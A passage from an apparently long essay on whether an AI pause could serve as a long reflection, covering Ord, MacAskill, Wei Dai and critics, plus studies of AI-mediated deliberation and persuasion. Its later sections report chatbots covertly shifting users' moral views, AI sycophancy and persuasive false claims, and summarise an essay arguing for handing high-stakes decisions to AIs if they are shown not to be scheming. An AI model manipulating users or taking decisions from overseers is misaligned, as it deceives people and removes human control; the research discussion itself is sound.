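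A falling population could slow that science down. Birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep their populations stable without immigration, and the world's population will eventually shrink if other countries follow. If it fell by 0.5% a year and the same share of people always did research, each year would contribute 0.5% less research than the one before, and all future research would add up to only 200 years of work at today's rate. After a thousand years, the world would have about 55 million people. The economist Charles Jones calls a future in which knowledge stops growing as humanity dwindles an "empty planet".

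This weakens the argument that ordinary science could take humanity to technological maturity given enough time. That argument allowed 100,000 years for discoveries that advanced AI might make in a century, but a shrinking humanity might never do the research those discoveries require. With advanced AI, discovery would depend much less on population size, because software could do the research.

Today's birth rates may not last for a thousand years, though. Families and cultures that have more children make up a growing share of the population, and governments might find ways to make raising children easier. Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher, so there is room to raise that share, and a tenfold increase would turn the 200 years into 2,000. People could also use narrow AI tools to get more done. A falling population is a serious obstacle to a permanent halt, but humanity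 would have centuries to do something about it.

An ageing population might also help to end the halt. A country with many pensioners and few workers would have a strong reason to want machines that could do nearly everything people do. Some of its voters might come to blame the ban for leaving them without anyone to look after them.

### How a halt would probably end

"Stopped for ever" is stable only if nobody lifts or evades the ban, no tyrant turns it to other uses, and no unrelated disaster destroys civilisation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year a halted world has a 1% chance of resuming AI development, a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, and a 0.05% chance of falling under a lasting tyranny. The free, halted world would then last 87 years on average, with about an 87% chance of ending in a return to AI development, 9% in catastrophe and 4% in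 tyranny.

If the ban becomes so entrenched that the yearly chance of resuming falls to 0.05%, while the yearly chances of catastrophe and tyranny stay the same, the halt lasts much longer, about 500 years on average. But it then has a 25% chance of ending in resumption, a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 25% chance of ending in tyranny. Making a ban harder to lift therefore makes it more likely that catastrophe or tyranny ends the halt.

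On these assumptions, permanent relinquishment would usually end with humanity dying of something else before it built advanced AI, and seldom with a billion quiet years without it. A pause that became permanent could then fail the survival standard as well as the flourishing standard, and the worry about lost potential would no longer depend on how highly we value a small, peaceful world.

The exception is a world that reduces its other dangers almost to nothing. It would have to control engineered diseases, prevent nuclear war and keep its own government honest for thousands of years, with or without much new science. That is possible, but a civilisation able to do all of it would also be unusually well prepared to build advanced AI safely. If it still declined, each generation could probably reverse that choice.

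## Whether a pause would work as a long reflection

Most supporters of a pause want time to make AI safe. Some also want time to decide what humanity should do with it. People who may one day fill a galaxy with minds ought to decide first whether to do so, and which kinds of mind are worth creating. Philosophers call a period set aside for such questions a long reflection. A pause that could serve as one might be worth having even if safety research went slowly.

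### Ord's three phases and MacAskill's version

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It then holds the long reflection, in which people work out what kind of future would be best. It pursues that future only after the reflection.

The first phase is demanding. *What is existential security* collects Ord's main passages on it. Humanity has to preserve its potential by dealing with the dangers it faces now, and protect that potential by building safeguards against dangers it hasn't yet met. Ord accepts some risk, but wants humanity to treat it as a budget that has to last for its whole future. If the risk began at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

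MacAskill had already described the idea in two interviews from 2018, parts of which MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagines a world with almost no risk of extinction and far more technology and intelligence than ours, where perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. His main reason is that thoughtful people have been badly wrong about ethics. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad, so he wants to leave as much as possible open at the start, including the method of moral reasoning. He allows that the reflection might end in a compromise, with different parts of civilisation pursuing different values.

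Estimates of how long this would take vary enormously.

| Who | Year | Suggested length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, first interview | 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| MacAskill, second interview | 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Wei Dai | 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Centuries or more |
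| Ord, replying to Wei Dai | 2026 | Ideally thousands of years |

Even the shortest of these periods is several times as long as the thirty years or so that Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 for learning to make superhuman intelligence safe. MacAskill defends the long periods by arguing that if civilisation may last for billions of years, ten thousand years is like a few minutes' thought before committing to a career for life.

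### Before superintelligence or after it

For years, readers could not tell whether Ord meant the long reflection to come before or after superintelligence. When Wei Dai asked him in July 2026, in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that he had meant before and thought MacAskill had too.

Ord wants the long reflection to delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People would hold each of these back until they were sure the risk was low, had worked out a safer version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. He is wary of giving the reflection any formal structure, because a badly designed one might trap humanity in a mistake.

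This version of the long reflection looks much more like an AI pause than MacAskill's 10,000-year debate does. It also fits what Ord wrote in 2020, when he compared the reflection to the Renaissance and said that life and progress in most areas would go on.

Ord may be wrong about MacAskill, though. In the second interview from 2018, MacAskill describes a world that has already learned to control its AI systems and lets them run the economy. He thinks it would be reckless to tell those systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments and leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He doesn't seem to be describing a world without advanced AI, so someone who wants a pause to serve as a long reflection can appeal more easily to Ord's version than to MacAskill's.

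### What a reflection needs and what a pause supplies

A long reflection needs safety, free inquiry, a variety of institutions, time, and some way to act on its conclusions.

A pause that worked perfectly would remove the danger from advanced AI for as long as it lasted, but by Ord's estimates the other dangers add up to about 9% a century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 3% chance of suffering a catastrophe during a thirty-year pause, but would probably suffer one during a thousand-year pause. If the risk started at 9% and fell by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example, humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 40%, compared with 90% if the risk started at 1%. People can get some thinking done in a few decades without first reaching existential security, but they would be foolish to spend a thousand years on it without that security.

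Ord would deal with current dangers and build good defences against new ones before starting the long reflection. A pause would probably start while those dangers were still present. He allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to wait, and thinks people should explore those while still working on security.

A pause leaves people free to argue about ethics but doesn't make them better at it. When an interviewer asked Ord in 2020 whether the reflection might end up looking like ordinary politics, he called the political debate of the day very poor. He wants a discussion that moves towards the truth and reaches conclusions people would still accept a thousand years later. The campaign to close data centres could make that harder. Bostrom fears that the public could come to see superintelligence as shameful, and a philosopher who then concluded that humanity should build it might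 struggle to get a hearing.

During a pause, institutions would probably stay about as varied as they are now. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill recommends greater cultural diversity and fairly free migration, since people's choice to move to a society is some evidence that life there is better. He also wants to stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting countries' populations. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks 2022) points out that these aims conflict. The United States and its allies are so powerful that a limit might force them to close their borders, and then migration to them would no longer provide that evidence. An AI treaty need not restrict migration, but the MIRI draft would give the United States and China a veto over an important part of the world's future, which is unlikely to increase variety.

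A pause most obviously provides time, though thirty years is not much. Even if all eight billion people spent the whole pause thinking about ethics, they would do about a quarter of one percent of the thinking in MacAskill's picture. Ord's standard is easier to meet. Humanity can act before it finishes the reflection, as long as it is confident about the broad shape of what it wants before each step that might be irreversible. A few decades could be enough to make progress on a fairly specific question, such as how to tell whether a computer program can suffer.

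The biggest gap is between reaching a conclusion and acting on it, because none of the proposed conditions for ending a pause requires humanity to know what it wants advanced AI for. The conditions that campaigners and drafters have proposed cover safety, misuse, public support and laws on matters such as employment. A pause could therefore end as soon as engineers solved the safety problem, even if the reflection had hardly begun.

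Adding a moral test to the exit conditions would close this gap, but it would also make the pause much more likely to become permanent. Engineers can at least imagine evidence that would settle whether a system is safe, while philosophers have argued about the good for over two thousand years without agreeing on what would settle the question. Ord makes the milder suggestion of delaying choices that would close off many others, or requiring a large supermajority for them, as constitutions do. A supermajority might agree to build advanced AI while a minority was still unpersuaded.

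Whether a pause would work also depends on who would be using the time. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, criticises people who expect to leave the hard moral questions to wiser descendants. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the terrible futures will already have been averted, and that the danger lies in the futures where such people never get control. The same problem applies to a pause. A society that would spend thirty years reflecting seriously would probably have handled AI fairly well anyway, while one that badly needed to reflect might spend the time on lobbying and weapons.

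### Whether moral progress came from reflection

Ord is optimistic because, he argues, people have made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, even though very few of them had the education and freedom to think about ethics, and those few were often out of touch with one another. He expects the reflection to succeed if humanity avoids getting stuck and gives it enough time.

*For A Deep Reflection* makes a similar argument by imagining that humanity had settled other stars earlier. A few hundred years ago, we might have taken slavery with us. Sixty years ago, we would have taken racial segregation, and today we might take factory farming. Each society would have been better off waiting. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show what changed people's minds during the wait.

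A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks moral progress came mostly from technology. A rich person in 1526 had many uses for slaves, but a rich person today can pay for a few chores and use machines for the rest. People now have more time to think about ethics, and public figures live in front of cameras, so they face worse consequences for cruelty. The commenter's best evidence is that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it, which suggests that people give up a wrong only when doing so takes little sacrifice.

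Aristotle would have understood this. He wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves.

But technology sometimes makes a wrong more profitable, as the cotton gin did for slavery in the American South. In Britain, a campaign of sermons, pamphlets and petitions against the slave trade began in 1787. Britain banned the trade in 1807, while many of its merchants were still making money from it, and Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. So one of history's great moral changes took 46 years from the start of organised campaigning, about the length of a long pause, though the campaigners had the advantage of religious and philosophical arguments that were already much older.

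The decline of violence, another popular example of moral progress, is weaker evidence than people often assume. MacAskill warns in the notes to *What We Owe the Future* that estimates of war deaths before the industrial age are highly uncertain, partly because they often depend on crude population estimates.

A sceptic might add that every society judges the past by the values it ended up with, so even aimless change would look like progress to the people at the end of it. That can't fully explain why the abolition of slavery looks like progress, since the slaves objected at the time. The sceptic's point is more troubling for changes where nobody was in a position to complain.

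Moral progress probably needed both argument and wealth. If so, a pause that stopped only advanced AI would leave most of these causes in place, because people could keep arguing and most of the economy could keep growing. For example, cheap meat grown without animals might end factory farming sooner than any work of philosophy, and people could still invent it under a ban on advanced AI. A pause would be much worse for moral progress if it became a general suspicion of new technology.

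### Whether people think worse without competition

Larks worries that a long reflection would damage the abilities it depends on. War and trade reward people who understand how the world works, and artists often do better work under constraints. Without such pressures, Larks expects ideas to spread because they are fun to believe or because people who doubt them are punished, whether or not the ideas are true. And if the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put their effort into politics and use moral arguments to demand a larger share. Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that resulted.

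Larks admits that nobody has clearly proposed to stop growth, and Ord has clarified that he doesn't want to. But the worry doesn't depend entirely on growth. Wei Dai raised it with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments on Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Wei Dai wrote that our best habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other countries wanted to avoid being conquered. He thought that without that pressure, standards of argument might drift like fashions in clothes, with nothing to correct them.

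Christiano agreed that competition is an important check on our thinking and that losing it would be scary. But he saw little evidence that societies slide back permanently, and he noted that insecure property and threats of violence seem to contribute to many of the worst cases.

Wei Dai thought people would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through ones that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. By his estimates, giving up competition altogether would lose about 5% of the future's value, and an AI pause would limit competition in only one field. If Wei Dai is closer to the truth, people deliberate so badly that they could easily end a pause with worse values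 than they started with.

In a comment on Larks's essay, Gloor suggests that people often become dedicated altruists out of desperation about the state of the world. In a secure world that had dealt with its worst problems, fewer people might feel that anything important depended on them. He says this would affect which values people arrived at, but doesn't say the effect would be bad. If a pause began before humanity reached security, people would still have many urgent causes to work on.

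### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to deep changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static life of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

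Ord calls Hanson's criticism a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning every change until the reflection was over. Ord's own proposal is indeed far narrower. But MacAskill did talk about spending tens of thousands of years not really trying to build civilisation in any particular way, so Hanson's impression is understandable.

The narrower version needs a rule for which changes to allow. A participant in the discussion at *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested allowing every change that people could in principle reverse, however difficult that would be. Another replied that if we ignore the difficulty, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible. Somebody would therefore have to decide how difficult was too difficult, and would have authority over the reflection after all.

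Ord's reply does not address the part of Hanson's objection that matters most for permanent relinquishment. Habit and vetoes could keep a single ban in place just as well as a ban on everything. A worldwide halt to AI that needs American and Chinese consent to end already faces this danger. Treating the halt as a long reflection would add to it, because anyone who wanted to keep the halt could always say sincerely that the thinking wasn't finished.

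One participant in the same discussion gave a reason to expect the opposite, arguing that nobody could hold back a technology that promised people large personal benefits fairly soon. The participant's example was a cure for ageing. Governments would hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anything that let people live beyond 120, just because philosophers had not decided whether an ageless society was a good idea. Advanced AI promises individuals at least as much. On this view, a pause would be more likely to end long before the reflection did than to outlast it.

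People can take Hanson's warning seriously and still prefer a long reflection. Another participant worried about an endless reflection but considered it better than extinction or a future in which competition had eroded human values. That position is reasonable, but it supports a pause only as the lesser evil, and no longer as a way to reach a future people had chosen.

### Stocker's objection

Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could not reach existential security without first settling many of the questions it was supposed to reflect on. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country that held all the bombs, and whether to accept either is among the biggest political questions. Human enhancement raises the same difficulty. MacAskill imagines that enhanced people might take part in the reflection, but whether to enhance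 people would surely be one of its subjects. EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes the criticism as a reason to doubt that security and reflection can be separate stages.

Ord saw part of this problem in *The Precipice* (2020). He admits that protecting humanity's potential means locking in some commitments, which is in tension with his principle of locking in as little as possible. He answers that a few small constraints can prevent much larger ones. He would also make the commitments soft, like a constitution that later generations can amend, but only with great difficulty.

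Some commitments are easier to reverse than others. Countries could undo a treaty to dismantle warheads by building new ones. A world government strong enough to guarantee peace for a thousand years might also be strong enough to prevent anyone from abolishing it, even if its constitution allowed them to.

A treaty to pause AI, like the MIRI draft, would create an international authority before anyone had reflected on whether the world should have one, but the authority would have power over chips and training runs and little else. A thirty-year pause therefore settles much less in advance than a reflection that has to wait for complete security, though it also gives less protection.

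Stocker's other main argument is that somebody would end the reflection early. Whoever first explored the galaxy might gain more than they lost by cutting the debate short. If everyone expected this, waiting would look pointless, and more people would be tempted to go first. He concludes that everyone would know the reflection had no chance of being completed.

The conclusion is too strong because it assumes that whoever goes first expects to get away with it and benefit. Someone who believes that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone has no selfish reason to build one. The temptation is strongest for people who think the danger is exaggerated. A reflection that persuaded most people of the danger would reduce the temptation, but it would have to persuade nearly everyone able to build a superintelligence.

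Stocker also asks whether 500 generations would give up their own interests for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. This is a strong objection to a 10,000-year reflection, but it hardly applies to a thirty-year pause, since many of those who made the sacrifice would live to see the pause end.

Stocker also doubts that there is an answer to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks good values can be incompatible. Athens had broad political participation, Sparta had discipline and military service, and no city could have had everything good about both. More thinking would not remove the conflict, though it might help people reach the kind of compromise MacAskill describes or recognize what would be a mistake on any view. But if people kept looking for a single answer that did not exist, the reflection would have no natural end. Stocker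 suspects that a society that enjoyed 10,000 years of collective philosophy might never want to stop.

### Wei Dai's "Long Self-Correction"

Wei Dai dislikes the name "long reflection" because it suggests that people only need more time to think. He believes people are too flawed to be trusted with extremely powerful technology, and that fixing this would take a long process that might fail. He calls this process the Long Self-Correction.

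He lists flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence. Every major moral theory has serious problems. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realise how bad they are. His examples are FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and MIRI in its early years, both of which he thinks trusted their own judgement far too much. People want power and status but rarely discuss this when they plan to improve the world. Flattery and clever arguments easily mislead them.

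Ord agreed with much of this and called the correction and the reflection parts of the same thing. He would add scientific knowledge about what is possible and about the drawbacks of each path. He wasn't fully convinced about the flaws, and said he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful claim.

They disagree mainly about the order. Wei Dai thinks humanity can become secure only once the correction is largely complete, because flawed people might take the process in an irreversibly wrong direction or overconfidently declare it finished too early. Ord thinks such traps would develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. He also thinks an informal process is hard to doom at the start, since philosophy has had no formal structure for three thousand years.

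Ord's reply depends on the traps being slow. Wei Dai had earlier given cable news and social media as recent examples of technology that unintentionally damaged public argument, and they took only a few decades to do it. A society with thousands of years could recover from that damage, but one in a thirty-year pause might decide about advanced AI while the damage was at its worst.

Wei Dai's diagnosis would also be a terrible test for when to end a pause. One reader asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and called that a non-starter. Another hoped that a mathematical model of the tension between technology and politics, tested against history, might supply an answer, but nobody has such a model. The judges would have to be human, with all the flaws on the list, including overconfidence. They would never certify humanity as ready if they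 were cautious, and might do so at once if they were careless. Wei Dai does not propose this as a legal test. But if advanced AI must wait until people have corrected themselves, the pause may be permanent.

The problem is less hopeless if people don't have to correct themselves alone. Scientists are fallible, but science improved because they found one another's mistakes. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that morality improved in a similar way, as ideas spread among people with different blind spots. Another commenter, setting a lower target, expects humanity to correct itself in the ordinary course of events if it avoids the few mistakes it couldn't survive or undo, so the main task is to prevent those. An AI pause is much better suited to that task than to improving human nature.

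### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal than the long reflection. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness who don't know their destination but can see that they should climb to higher ground. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

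He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but their designs have usually appalled later generations. Other reformers fix the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives them little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and very low catastrophic risk. He also wants people to reflect on their values, better arguments to win out over time, and many futures to remain possible. Besides providing time, a successful worldwide pause would help meet some of these needs. Rival powers that had stopped racing each other would have shown that they could cooperate when the stakes were high, and they could use the same inspectors and negotiating habits to deal with other weapons.

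Wei Dai points out that MacAskill presents viatopia as something to aim for after superintelligence, whereas the Long Self-Correction comes before. But the definition of viatopia doesn't require superintelligence to come first. A world without advanced AI could be on track for a near-best future, and so be a viatopia, if it was safe, thoughtful and free to change course. If the best futures need advanced AI, though, a paused world is a viatopia only while people can still end the pause, no matter how pleasant it is or how much philosophy its people do.

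MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. That is good advice for a pause only if its drafters choose carefully which structures to protect. They could make the rights to free debate and migration, and the limits on the enforcers' power, very hard to repeal, while keeping the ban on advanced AI much easier to change.

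## Whether good moral reflection needs the help of advanced AI

A pause gives people time to think about the future they want, but it may also deny them the best help in doing so. If good reflection needs advanced AI, a world that won't build it until it has finished reflecting will wait forever. If people can reflect well with the AI they already have, or with none, they lose much less by pausing. The question matters even more if the pause becomes permanent, because the models that existed when it began may then be the most capable ones humanity ever has.

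Moral reflection requires people to find arguments, check them, gather facts, learn what everyone else thinks, and reach some agreement. AI is much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### Finding arguments and checking them

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that scientists often have to wait for experiments, while philosophers only need to think. AI that could think as well as a good philosopher might therefore speed up philosophy more than chemistry. In a decade, a thousand copies of such a system could do as much work as one philosopher would in ten thousand years.

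More arguments are useful only if people can tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose that ten in every hundred new arguments are sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. They accept 9 sound arguments and 18 unsound ones, so a third of what they accept is sound, and at these rates that share stays the same however many arguments are produced. If AI makes the unsound arguments more convincing, and reviewers accept 60% of them, the share falls to a seventh. If AI instead helps reviewers check arguments, and they accept only 5% of the unsound ones, the share rises to two-thirds.

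Current models seem to be weakest at judging arguments. *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 tests of five skills: picking arguments out of a text, assessing perspectives, reasoning, writing arguments, and judging how good an argument is. Across five families of models, judging quality was the hardest. Larger models scored higher, but mainly on the first three skills.

The evidence from philosophy is more encouraging. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compares how well different models judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This was not guaranteed, because safety training might have made newer models less able to question widely accepted ideas. Worked examples in the prompt prevented some mistakes, but not all.

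These results don't show that AI can discover moral truths that people have missed, because the answer key for a test of moral judgement has to come from people. A model that understood ethics better than its graders would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

### Learning what everyone thinks

The best-known attempt to use AI to help people agree is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise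 the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the spring of 2023. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of the human mediators. That lead is modest, but the machine took seconds rather than the minutes the mediators needed. Tessler and colleagues add that the groups were less divided afterwards.

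The machine weighted majority and minority opinions properly at first, but gave the minority too much weight after it had processed the criticisms. This fault could be useful when the minority is right, as when opponents of slavery were a small minority, but it would equally have favoured a minority that defended slavery.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that a system designed to produce consensus may work against real deliberation. The objection is especially serious in ethics, because mediation can show what the participants are willing to accept, but they may all be wrong. A fair mediator in the Britain of 1750 might well have drafted a statement that accepted the slave trade, partly because no slaves would have been in the group.

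Some people may also refuse to take part. In a German study of 1,850 people, participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. But they were judging the idea without having seen what an AI mediator could produce.

More recent work has tried using AI to stand in for absent people. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins debates on the user's behalf, writing an opinion and ranking the proposed group statements. Users can correct anything their agent has written. By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and had held 140 debates.

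The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each debate. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

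Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if the gap is real, a society that delegated its reflection to AI might think it had reached a consensus when it had mostly collected the output of a few similar models. Interviews seem to help, but they take up time that the agents were supposed to save people.

### What talking to AI does to people's opinions

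People who use AI to reflect may end up believing whatever it argues for. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

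The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers. Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed.

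AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. AI can therefore be a good way to gather facts, but people can't reliably tell from a conversation which model to trust.

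When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change anyone's values for life. People who consulted AI every day for thirty years might be affected much more, but no experiment has lasted that long.

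Those conversations were about policy, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested moral judgements in a much smaller experiment. 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and others with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and they didn't realise it was trying to persuade them. The shifts were large and had grown two weeks later, while the other chatbot had no effect.

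The study had only 53 participants, so the size of these shifts is very uncertain. It is still worrying that the same method worked in both directions, because this suggests that people were responding to the chatbot's instructions more than to the merits of the case. A society could require AI advisers to argue both sides, or to write slowly and briefly. But slowing the AI down in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment also made people feel they had learned less, so a rule that made AI safer might make it less helpful.

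### The case for relying on AI more

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that AI could overload people with information, persuade them too easily, and produce sophisticated arguments for false claims. But he thinks the benefits could well be greater, and that society is more likely to rely on AI too little than too much. Governments may be slow to adopt good AI advisers because of privacy rules, procurement rules or distrust.

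He suggests speeding up work on AI for checking facts, forecasting, diplomacy, and advising politicians or people choosing a career. An independent agency could rate models on whether they help users form true beliefs. Donors could also pay for AI to research humanity's biggest strategic and philosophical questions as soon as it is good enough, and companies could help it get there sooner by collecting better training data on how to judge arguments.

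Most of these suggestions don't require advanced AI. Existing models can already check facts and give advice, and an agency could start rating them now. Only the research proposal clearly needs something close to a human researcher.

MacAskill also wants AI advisers to have good moral character, just as we would rather have a president surrounded by decent people than by yes-men. Ideally, the advisers would be uncertain about ethics and try to do whatever turned out to be good. He doubts that companies will build them this way, because companies want predictable models that avoid controversy. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models are some evidence to the contrary. In them, the company treats ethics as an open inquiry and hopes that Claude will follow the true ethics, if there is one.

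*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, goes much further and argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions itself. The essay's reasons are that people can build AI to be virtuous, whereas evolution did not shape us for that purpose, and that AI could become much more intelligent than people and make decisions faster. Like MacAskill, Bentham's Bulldog suspects that our own society is making grave moral mistakes, and therefore wants AIs that change their values in response to good arguments rather than preserve the values of the 21st century.

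According to the essay, advice alone would not be enough because people ignore inconvenient moral conclusions. Most people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and they would probably also ignore an AI adviser that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a small piece of evidence against this. People who talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had an unrelated conversation, while people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. But giving up part of a pound is much easier than giving up meat, and about four and a half months later there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

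Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for handing power to AIs. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. They should be excellent at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. They should also have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, people should have a legal way to take power back. Humans might also keep the solar system while AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe.

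The essay roughly guesses that if the best possible world is worth 1, a good compromise between moral views is worth less than 0.1, and a world that people run without much moral guidance is worth less than 0.01. If these guesses are right, a handover to AI with more than a 1% chance of leading to the best world is better than never handing over, even if every other outcome is worthless. The threshold is this low mostly because the essay assigns so little value to a human-run future.

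These arguments allow for delay. Bentham's Bulldog wants to wait until people know how to make AI safe, and expects that within 500 years we will either know how or be dead. But Bentham's Bulldog also worries that steps to prevent a handover of decisions to AI in the near future would make one less likely ever to happen. Other critics of a pause have a similar fear about AI development, that a temporary halt would become permanent.

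Bentham's Bulldog thinks people may be too slow to manage the very rapid changes that superintelligence would cause. This argument for needing AI's help is much weaker if nobody builds superintelligence, because most of those changes won't happen and people can take decades over a decision.

The essay also compares a human veto over AI decisions to a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Everyone can see who wins a chess game, but if people vetoed an AI's recommendation to fill a galaxy with trillions of minds whose lives were barely worth living, they might never find out whether they had prevented a terrible mistake or blocked a great moral discovery. Asking philosophers whether the AI reasoned well would help only if they could resist a clever bad argument, and nobody has tested whether they can when the AI is better at philosophy than they are.

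Bentham's Bulldog also claims that Claude is not coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, it would probably make better decisions than most presidents. Comparing AI with real leaders is reasonable, since they would make the decisions during a pause. But if existing models already reason better than presidents, leaders could get much of the benefit by consulting those models, and the world could stop developing new ones.

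### Wei Dai's case for pausing first

Wei Dai fears that AI will get better at almost everything else before it gets better at philosophy. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's work, he argues for pausing as soon as possible and using the pause to fix this problem.

Dai argues that to train AI, developers need either enormous amounts of good data or quick, easy ways to tell whether an answer is right. A program either runs or crashes, and a computer can check a formal proof. Nobody has a similar test for a theory of ethics, or for a plan whose results will take fifty years to appear. He therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics, coding, science and the manipulation of people more than it speeds up philosophy or long-term strategy.

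He thinks AI might even slow philosophy down. If it gets better at producing plausible arguments than at making real progress, it could convince people of its own mistakes. It could also flatter users by persuading them that their bad ideas are good, which researchers call sycophancy. This is the case in the hundred-arguments example where reviewers accept 60% of the unsound ones.

Moorhouse, who was answering questions in the thread, agrees with part of this. He sees no strong reason why AI could not reason about morality as genuinely as people do. But he accepts that a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. AI might therefore learn something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

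Dai suggests that researchers could use a pause to study metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and then use the results to make AI better at philosophy. They could also try to persuade companies to build AIs that are uncertain about ethics, and look for ways to make such AIs safe. Elsewhere, Dai says that more philosophers should work on problems of AI safety. He thinks they would usually be more useful explaining the problems to AI researchers than trying to solve them directly, because solving them is very hard.

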